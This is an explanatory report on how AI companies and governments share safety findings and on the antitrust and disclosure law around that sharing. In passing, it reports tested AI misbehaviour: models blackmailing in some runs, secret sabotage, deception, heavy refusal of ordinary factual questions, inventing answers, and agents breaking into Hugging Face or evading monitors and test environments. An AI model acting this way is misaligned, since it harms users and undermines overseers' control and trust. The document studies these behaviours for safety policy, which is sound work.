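Whether news of a rival's progress makes developers less careful depends a lot on how much better winning is than coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives countries a safety level of 1 if they pause and 0.85 if they race, and lets the winner's advantage vary. If the 0.85 means that racing carries a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves a country with nothing, and coming second safely is worth 90% as much as winning, then even a country that was certain to win the race would do better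 to pause and lose. It would have little reason to hurry when it heard that a rival had made progress.

The models also give different results for wide gaps. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead never makes the winner less careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. Telling a very hostile rival that it is far behind might therefore make it reckless.

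AI companies that come second still release their systems, so the loser of a race could also cause a disaster, which the simplest models rule out. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both sides became less careful, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. A safety method that reaches only the leading company would do less good in such a race, so the case for sharing it with everyone is stronger.

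Finally, some models assume a fixed rate of safety progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fixes the rate at which both players learn to make AI safe, and lists this as a limitation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety also improves at a set rate, whatever the companies do. Neither model can show whether a company would cut its own safety research because it expected to read a competitor's. If many companies did this, sharing would prevent some duplicated work but could slow the safety progress that makes a careful pace possible.

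## How do companies and governments exchange safety information in private?

A company that doesn't want to publish a finding can still share it with a few organisations it trusts. This can keep dangerous details from attackers while saving other safety teams from repeating the work. Since 2025, AI companies and governments have set up or proposed several ways to do this. Most cover warnings and test results, which help prevent accidents and misuse. They are much less useful to researchers trying to avoid repeating each other's failed experiments.

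### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Every member company of the industry body signed its March 2025 agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members now include Amazon and Meta as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and it covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way of poisoning the training data.
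- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share clues about who the attackers are and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or operating without human control.

Suppose Microsoft's testers find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Microsoft can send it confidentially through the Forum, and the other members can try it on their own models and fix any that are vulnerable. Before the agreement, the Forum practised with public material, alerting researchers at other companies when Anthropic published jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

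The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchange secure, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether every member receives every report, or whether a company that never contributes can keep reading what the others send.

Members may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a May brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine, including model evaluations, safeguards and safety research. A company may also use the information to generate training data that fixes a known safety gap, so it could train its model to resist a jailbreak that a competitor found.

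None of the three categories names alignment methods. A member can use a shared jailbreak in its research, but the published terms don't clearly cover sending back a new way of training models to be honest, or a report that such a method failed. Members do seem to share some remedies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says that members had exchanged "enhanced safety protocols" along with collections of jailbreaks. The Forum doesn't explain the phrase, which could mean anything from a filter design to a staff checklist.

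The Forum also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. Sharing probably saves the most work here, because every member needs test questions about dangerous biology and only experts can write good ones. Publishing the questions could help attackers, so without a private channel each company would have to write its own.

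Sharing jailbreaks prevents more duplicated work when they are easy to find. Suppose six companies each have a 30% chance of finding a particular jailbreak this month, and it works on all their models. If they share what they find, each company's chance of knowing about it rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Without sharing, only 1.8 companies would find it on average, so sharing prevents at most about one repeat discovery. If each company instead has a 70% chance of finding it, 4.2 would do so on average, and about three of those discoveries would be repeats.

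When a jailbreak is obscure, sharing it therefore mostly protects companies that would have missed it, and when it is obvious, mostly saves them work. The calculation assumes that the companies search independently and that the first to find the jailbreak reports it before the others find it, since sharing saves no work if they all find it in the same week.

The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gives no figures for how many reports members sent, how many faults they fixed or how much work they saved. The Forum is also reporting on its own members, and nobody outside can check the claim.

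Reports about capabilities carry a risk that reports about jailbreaks don't, because they reveal how advanced a model is. If a company warns its competitors that its new model can help design a virus, the limits on use can stop them from using the report in their capability research, but their managers will still know that they are behind. In some of the race models, developers who learn this cut corners on safety.

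In April 2026, members reportedly used the channel for a more commercial purpose, to stop others from copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which may require asking the stronger model a huge number of questions. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, so sharing information could reveal that the same people are behind suspicious accounts at several companies. Preventing distillation could also help safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies would want to prevent it anyway to protect their sales, so their cooperation here is little evidence of whether they would share information when doing so meant losing an advantage.

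The Forum plans to let other frontier companies take part and to open more channels to governments. It worries that companies will share less if telling the Forum about a problem can trigger a legal duty to report it. It would prefer governments to require reports only of serious incidents and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. That would suit its members, who could then decide which near misses to disclose. The Forum may also be right that people are more candid when they don't fear a penalty.

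### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. They showed each other their results to catch misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

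Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain why Anthropic wanted to do the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Much of the work on testing alignment happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. Designing a test also involves so many choices that no single team can try them all.

Anthropic put most of its effort into an AI auditor that posed as users and tried to draw out bad behaviour. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI (2025) used more conventional tests, such as hiding a password in a model's instructions and trying to trick the model into revealing it.

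| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: requests for help with harmful acts | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic: sycophancy | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
| Anthropic: chance to blackmail someone | o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| Anthropic: secret sabotage during an ordinary task | Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they handled the tools better |
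| OpenAI: protecting a password | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI: factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and invented more |
| OpenAI: 13 situations that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the two companies |

These results can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI had developed most of its deception scenarios by looking for faults in its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail test around Claude's known problems. The models are also all old by now. The exercise is still useful evidence of what competitors can learn from each other.

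Both companies learned a lot about their tests. Bowman and colleagues had built their auditing setup for Claude, with tool commands written as ordinary text. This format was unfamiliar to GPT-4o and o3, which made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, often writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss a flaw like this.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its automatic grader for jailbreaks. In one test, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Claude Opus 4, which told the landlord to follow fair housing law and accept anyone who qualified. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between the Claude models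 and its own best models.

It is harder to tell which faults each company had missed in its own models. OpenAI found that Claude often complied with harmful requests reworded as questions about the past, and it recommended that Anthropic look into Claude's high refusal rate. Anthropic said OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its models, but did not say which limitations it had been unaware of. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models mostly matched its existing priorities. It singled out Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing, spiritual talk and bizarre behaviour as new kinds of scenario, and treated the results as further confirmation that its models behaved well in unusual situations.

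OpenAI also noted that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda. The two companies had evidently been building tests for some of the same faults in private. This is a rare first-hand sign of overlap between competitors, though neither company estimated how much work it involved. The overlap had some value, because comparing two different tests for the same fault can reveal mistakes in either one.

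If the companies had published complete lists of the faults they found, they could also have estimated how many both of them missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 are about half of the total, which is therefore

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

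Together the teams have found 25 faults, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. In practice, both teams would probably find the same easy faults, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Anthropic didn't expect to do this often. Bowman and colleagues found that direct coordination took a lot of organising and required experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more people with less effort. That October, Anthropic released its auditing tools as Petri.

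Accounts conflict on the status of talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about a second round of testing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a new agreement that, unlike the first, would be legally binding. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), written for an investment site, reported that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through.

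The most careful account is *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It attributes the story to one person, who said that the companies and their lawyers had held the talks earlier in the year. It was unclear whether they had reached a deal, and neither company would comment. None of these accounts describes any new tests.

Under the proposed terms, each company would get access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data. Each could therefore warn the other about a fault only after customers were already using the model. Deleting the data would reassure both sides, but it would make it harder to find out later why a model had failed. Outsiders could check the results only if the companies published them, as they did in 2025.

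### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The latest detailed accounts, from late September, describe the body as still being planned.

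The new body would be modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, it would not answer to a government regulator. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, puts more weight on public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

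According to Stan, the body would write common rules on how companies test a model before release, how they report incidents and who qualifies as an outside auditor. Common standards could prevent some duplicated evaluation work. An auditor who visits three companies may now need three sets of tests and three report formats, and the results may not be comparable. If two companies described incidents the same way, a third could more easily tell whether it had the same problem. Research teams would still not learn from these standards whether somebody else had already tried their ideas.

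The new body could also create duplication. According to 李, the working group was still discussing whether it should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. Some members thought the centre had too few resources and wanted to add to its tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. Running the same tests on the same models would be wasteful unless one organisation was deliberately checking the other.

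Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be in the first group whose models the body would assess. Some in the industry feared its standards would make it harder for such competitors to enter the market. Stan notes that the founders hadn't said how they would enforce the standards. Outsiders' ability to check the body's work would depend on how much of its audits and incident reports it published, which is also undecided.

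### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Evaluators with access to several companies might notice duplicated work that the companies can't see. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Mint reported.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

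In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The evaluators can share what they learn at one company with others by publishing it. Suppose METR finds that a monitor at Anthropic misses sabotage that an AI agent spreads over several days. It could publish the general weakness without describing the monitor, and other companies could test their own monitors for the same problem. But if the weakness depends on how Anthropic built the monitor, redacting those details might remove what other companies need to find it. If publication is delayed, they might also build the same flaw into their own systems in the meantime.

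Passing lessons between companies in private is more difficult. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might learn that one company had abandoned a method just as the other was starting on it. Confidentiality presumably prevents it from saying so. If its staff have seen a safeguard fail at Anthropic, they will still know what to try at OpenAI, even if they can't explain why. This helps OpenAI find faults, but OpenAI could still spend months on a method that Anthropic has already abandoned.

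These evaluators are the closest yet to the auditors of unpublished research that the closed-door essay proposed. But Mint describes their purpose as examining how models behave and how companies respond to serious safety issues. Measuring duplication would require comparing lists of finished and abandoned projects at two companies. METR may be the only outside organisation that could do this, if both companies allowed it.

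CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 3 December 2026 that companies in a White House accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The companies at the meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. If each company hires a different auditor, no auditor will see when two companies make the same mistake. A shared auditor could spot mistakes that companies have in common, but it would also know more companies' secrets, and a blind spot in its methods would affect every company it audited.

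### What national safety institutes share

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models from several companies for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release. They publish general findings, research and software, but generally withhold companies' confidential information and the details of some tests. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, and questions about weapons could help someone build a weapon.

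Governments might want to repeat each other's work because small differences in how a tester runs a test can change the result. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore found this in November 2024, when they led an early joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to make things up about a text it had been given.

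Without that knowledge, two governments that got different scores for the same model might think one of them had made a mistake. Once they agree on a method, they can divide up the tests and trust each other's results, which would prevent a lot of duplicated testing. Outsiders can also repeat such tests on Llama, which anyone can download, but not on an unreleased model that a company has lent to an institute.

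The British and American institutes also tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before Anthropic released it that autumn. Each ran its own tests, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Anthropic got two independent checks, but two sets of testers had to prepare for the same model. For biological weapons, the second check is probably worth having, since missing a real danger could be far worse than spending a few extra weeks on testing.

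An institute could also pass on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on the practices and controls they most urgently need, especially for risks that arise while a model is in development. The results could later become formal standards. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to sharing methods. If three companies have each worked out how to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment, the institute could combine what they learned so that a fourth doesn't have to start from scratch. The resulting guidance would be public, though the evidence behind it might not be.

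The institute doesn't try to impose requirements and relies on companies to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in the country's oversight. Relying on cooperation limits what an institute can share. If it told one company about another's failed project, the second company might stop showing it anything. Legal powers would secure access to the models, but companies could still become less candid about things an inspector wouldn't think to ask for.

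### What rival states could work on together

Britain and the United States can exchange test results because they are allies, but China and the United States each worry that joint research would help the other get ahead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) argues that the risk of cooperating depends on the research area. For each area, the paper considers whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do harm.

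They concluded that two areas may be suitable. One is verification, which means finding ways to confirm that a country or company is keeping an agreement. For example, a device attached to a data centre might confirm that nobody was training a model above an agreed size there, without revealing anything else about the work. The other is shared protocols, such as an agreed procedure for responding when an AI system escapes from a test.

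Protocols for responding to accidents are fairly safe to discuss because a country can explain them without explaining how it builds its models. Joint testing for dangerous capabilities is riskier. Scientists from both countries might have to reveal dangerous knowledge to compare tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, and the results would show each government how advanced the other's models were.

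If China and the United States each built a verification device alone, neither would trust the other's and both might have to start again, a problem that most duplicated research doesn't have. Working together would prevent this, and each side could look for hidden flaws as the design developed. No large joint project between the two countries has tested Bucknall and colleagues' argument about which topics are safest for cooperation.

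In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be valuable in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could find out fairly quickly who was responsible. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, officials in Beijing might think it was a deliberate attack. American officials could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and how to stop the agents.

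A channel like this might also keep one country from repeating the other's accident if the warning explained the cause. It is much less likely to prevent duplicated research, since a government reporting an accident has no reason to describe the experiments its scientists have tried. The public has little way to check whether either country uses the channel. A long period without warnings could mean that there were no incidents, or that neither government wanted to admit to one.

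## What does the law let companies share, and what must they disclose?

Companies that exchange safety information in private have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. US law probably lets them share most safety methods, but it is much less permissive about agreements on when to release a model or how fast to develop one. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to disclose their safety policies and some test results, but do not require companies to publish their research methods.

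### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. In autumn 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight explained how courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

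Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less. Once a court puts an agreement in this group, it doesn't consider whether the agreement harmed anyone or whether the companies meant well. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

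Safety doesn't easily count as a benefit in this weighing. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cut-price engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defense because a company can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would therefore do better to argue that sharing a safety method gives customers more reliable products, rather than that racing is dangerous.

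Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. Publishing a paper doesn't involve an agreement with competitors, so it carries almost no risk under this law. Antitrust law therefore can't explain why a company doesn't publish its failed experiments, though it might explain why its researchers don't discuss them privately with rival companies.

### Methods, release dates and slowdowns

If OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other their methods for detecting when a model is lying, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The companies would have a good defence, because neither would have agreed to sell less or charge more, and both might end up with better products. An autumn 2026 analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, compares sharing defensive techniques, weaknesses and incident reports to the cybersecurity exchanges that regulators already accept. Sharing the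 methods would be riskier if the companies also promised to keep them from everyone else or to stop looking for better ones.

Exchanging release dates is legally riskier. Suppose two companies both plan to release a model in March. Each wants two more months for testing but fears losing customers to the other. If each learns that the other is willing to wait until May, both can wait. In some of the race models, this kind of reassurance lets developers be careful. But fear of losing customers also makes companies compete, and customers would get both models later. A court might weigh the exchange under the rule of reason, or treat it as evidence of a secret agreement to delay.

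An open agreement to slow development carries the most risk, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save a slowdown if a court decided its only purpose was to restrict production. They think a court would view joint investment in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even one that outsiders could verify.

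The legal risk is lowest for the information that would save the most research work. For example, sharing a detection method can save another team months, while sharing a release date carries more legal risk and saves no research work. Research plans are harder to classify, because sharing them can prevent duplicated work but also hints at future products.

Companies could prevent even more duplication by dividing up research topics, but they would then be agreeing not to compete with each other's research. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of a similar agreement. It said they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them, and that this had delayed cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting the allegations.

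### Joint research that companies register

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research in two ways. Courts must judge the research by the rule of reason in antitrust cases. And if companies notify the government within 90 days of their agreement, anyone harmed by an antitrust violation can claim only their actual loss from the companies, instead of the usual three times that amount.

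This could make a large difference to a company's lawyers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they see a 1% chance that customers will sue over an exchange of methods and prove $200 million of harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is 1% of $600 million, or $6 million. If the exchange saves the company $3 million of research, it isn't worth the risk. Registration lowers the expected cost to $2 million, which makes the exchange worthwhile. Even a small chance of a lawsuit can therefore prevent useful sharing.

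Registration doesn't prevent lawsuits, and it doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs or marketing plans that the research doesn't need. It also suits formal projects better than quick conversations. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, argues that AI researchers often need to contact someone at another company immediately, before there is any contract to register. For example, a researcher who finds a new jailbreak wants to warn other companies that day.

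The government publishes the names of the companies in each registered project and a general description of the project's aims. For AI safety, such notices would give outsiders a partial list of which companies were working together and on what, which could help them avoid repeating the work.

### From the withdrawn guidelines to the 2026 bill

From 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, had guidelines on when competitors could work together. The guidelines didn't mention AI, but they described some kinds of joint research that the agencies wouldn't normally challenge. For example, a joint project was usually safe if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it.

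The agencies valued having three separate efforts because competitors have a reason to hurry and may try different ideas. Someone worried about duplication might see this as waste, but as the earlier probability model showed, a second team is often worth having, especially if it takes a different approach.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among several groups that asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical blog post, comments closed in May and the agencies had issued no replacement by the time the post was published.

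In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying his team talked about information sharing between AI companies "every single day". He was open to new approaches but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

On 23 July, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced a bill to give AI companies more protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

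- sharing information or help to deal with a serious AI security risk
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk, after giving the Justice Department written notice

The risks include hostile states stealing or copying models, help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself dangerously. Companies would have to show that they acted in good faith and almost solely to address these risks. They still couldn't fix prices, divide up markets or exchange information about costs.

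The bill would probably protect OpenAI and Anthropic if they swapped methods for detecting deception, because a deceptive model can be harder for people to control. The exemption covers information, software, data and staff, and it doesn't exclude failed experiments. But a company that received a method would have to use it for security and limit other uses. If it also used the method to make a product more attractive to customers, it might lose the protection.

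A lot of safety research also falls outside the bill. For example, a way to stop a chatbot from flattering its users might not address any of the listed risks. Companies could still share it under ordinary antitrust law, but the bill wouldn't reduce their legal uncertainty.

Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would have to notify the Justice Department before they started, but they wouldn't have to wait for permission, and the public wouldn't see the notice. The department could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies couldn't prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall danger. For example, it might argue that slowing American companies would let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

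The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers had worked on an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute. They argue that even a cautious agreement may now be risky. A recent executive order asked companies to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might allow more time if their competitors did the same, but an agreement among them could look like a joint limit on output.

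Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. By September, the idea had become much more controversial.

### Dario Amodei's call for coordination

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was alarmed by OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and by how much AI was speeding up AI research. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

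The antitrust problem comes from the agreement between companies. Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Holland & Knight mention that companies might discuss limits on the computing power used for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. These are much closer to limits on output than a shared detection method is.

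Officials reacted coolly. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who by then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and promised a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern. Two Biden-era officials largely agreed. Lina Khan, who had run the FTC, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the antitrust division, said real collaboration on safety needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

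The companies wanted different things. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, noted that these talks seemed to concern general safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right about the law. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is more than a waiver for conversations.

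Bloomberg reported in late September that the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special protection. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. They didn't want Congress to write detailed rules that technology might soon make obsolete. The Chamber didn't name the people it quoted or say how many answered, so the responses are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

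That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including audits and limits on how quickly AI could improve itself. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress aren't making a private agreement. It would also take the decision away from a few large companies.

### Does fear of antitrust law prevent useful sharing?

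Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because an investigation alone would be bad enough to deter them. He says that exchanging alignment methods and tests would, among other benefits, avoid redundant work, and that sharing information about incidents would prevent repeated mistakes. He wants Congress or regulators to say clearly which kinds of cooperation are legally safe.

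The best evidence for this is testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security, he said its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all because of antitrust concerns. Stopping competitors from copying their models would protect the members' profits, so a lack of interest can't explain why they didn't discuss it. Anthropic also asked for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, well before the recent dispute.

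However, the companies have cooperated quite a lot without an exemption. They signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law, because it gives them a respectable reason for withholding research they don't want to share anyway. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

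If antitrust law were the main obstacle to sharing, the companies would probably publish most of the safety research that is safe to release, since publishing requires no agreement with competitors. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo and the accounts of resistance at OpenAI suggest other reasons for secrecy. Antitrust law better explains why companies don't privately discuss work that is too sensitive or unfinished to publish.

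Officials may be right that safety work is already lawful, but that doesn't fully answer Felstead. A company that wants certainty can ask the Justice Department to review its plan or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months, during which another company could finish and publish the same work.

### The fear of a cartel

Critics are more worried about what companies would do with an exemption. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The column argues that large companies can easily afford audits, while startups can't. For example, if a common standard required $10 million of testing for each new model, testing one model would cost 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10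 billion a year, but half for one that earns $20 million.

Companies could also choose a safety threshold that their own models already meet and a rival's doesn't. AI Central points out that a company that helps set the threshold has some influence over when its competitors can release a model. The rule might still be justified, and its supporters might be sincere. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have good intentions but argues that his plan would protect established companies like Anthropic from newcomers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

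These objections are strongest against slowdowns and common standards. They apply much less to a safety method that any company can use, since it would help a startup that can't afford its own research team. But they still apply if the large companies share methods only with each other. Just Security notes that no startups belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its members' exchanges could reduce duplicated work at the largest companies but not elsewhere. Companies could partly answer the critics by publishing what they safely can and letting smaller developers see the rest under the same rules.

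### The cybersecurity policy of 2014

People who think guidance would be enough often point to cybersecurity. Companies used to hesitate to warn competitors about attacks because their lawyers had told them that doing so might break antitrust law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of this kind.

The statement mainly covers technical information, such as a sample of code that identifies a virus or the internet address an attack comes from. A bank that shares this information with a competitor reveals almost nothing about its prices or plans. Similarly, an AI company reveals little about its business by sharing a jailbreak that works on several models. Sharing a new training method may reveal more, including how the company builds its products and what it expects to release next.

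The statement also describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. Customers, competitors and state governments can still sue, although a court may find the agencies' view persuasive. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015, about 20 months after the statement. The act protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared certain information for cybersecurity. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues that AI companies have no equivalent protection for sharing information about threats.

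A statement for AI similar to the 2014 one could be quick to write and would probably help companies share information about jailbreaks, incidents and tests. To reduce duplicated research, it would also have to cover methods and failed experiments, which the 2014 statement had no reason to include. It could do little to protect agreements to slow development, since regulators can't promise that a court will accept them.

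### What companies have to disclose

Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to publish what the law requires each of them to publish. California, New York and the European Union all now have disclosure rules for the most capable models. The required disclosures contain little about research, probably because the rules are mainly meant to help governments and the public judge the risks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
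|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Public | Public | Regulator, with a public summary where needed |
| Test results | Public summary for each new model; the state also receives summaries of risks from internal use | Public summary for each new model | Detailed report to the regulator, with a public summary where needed |
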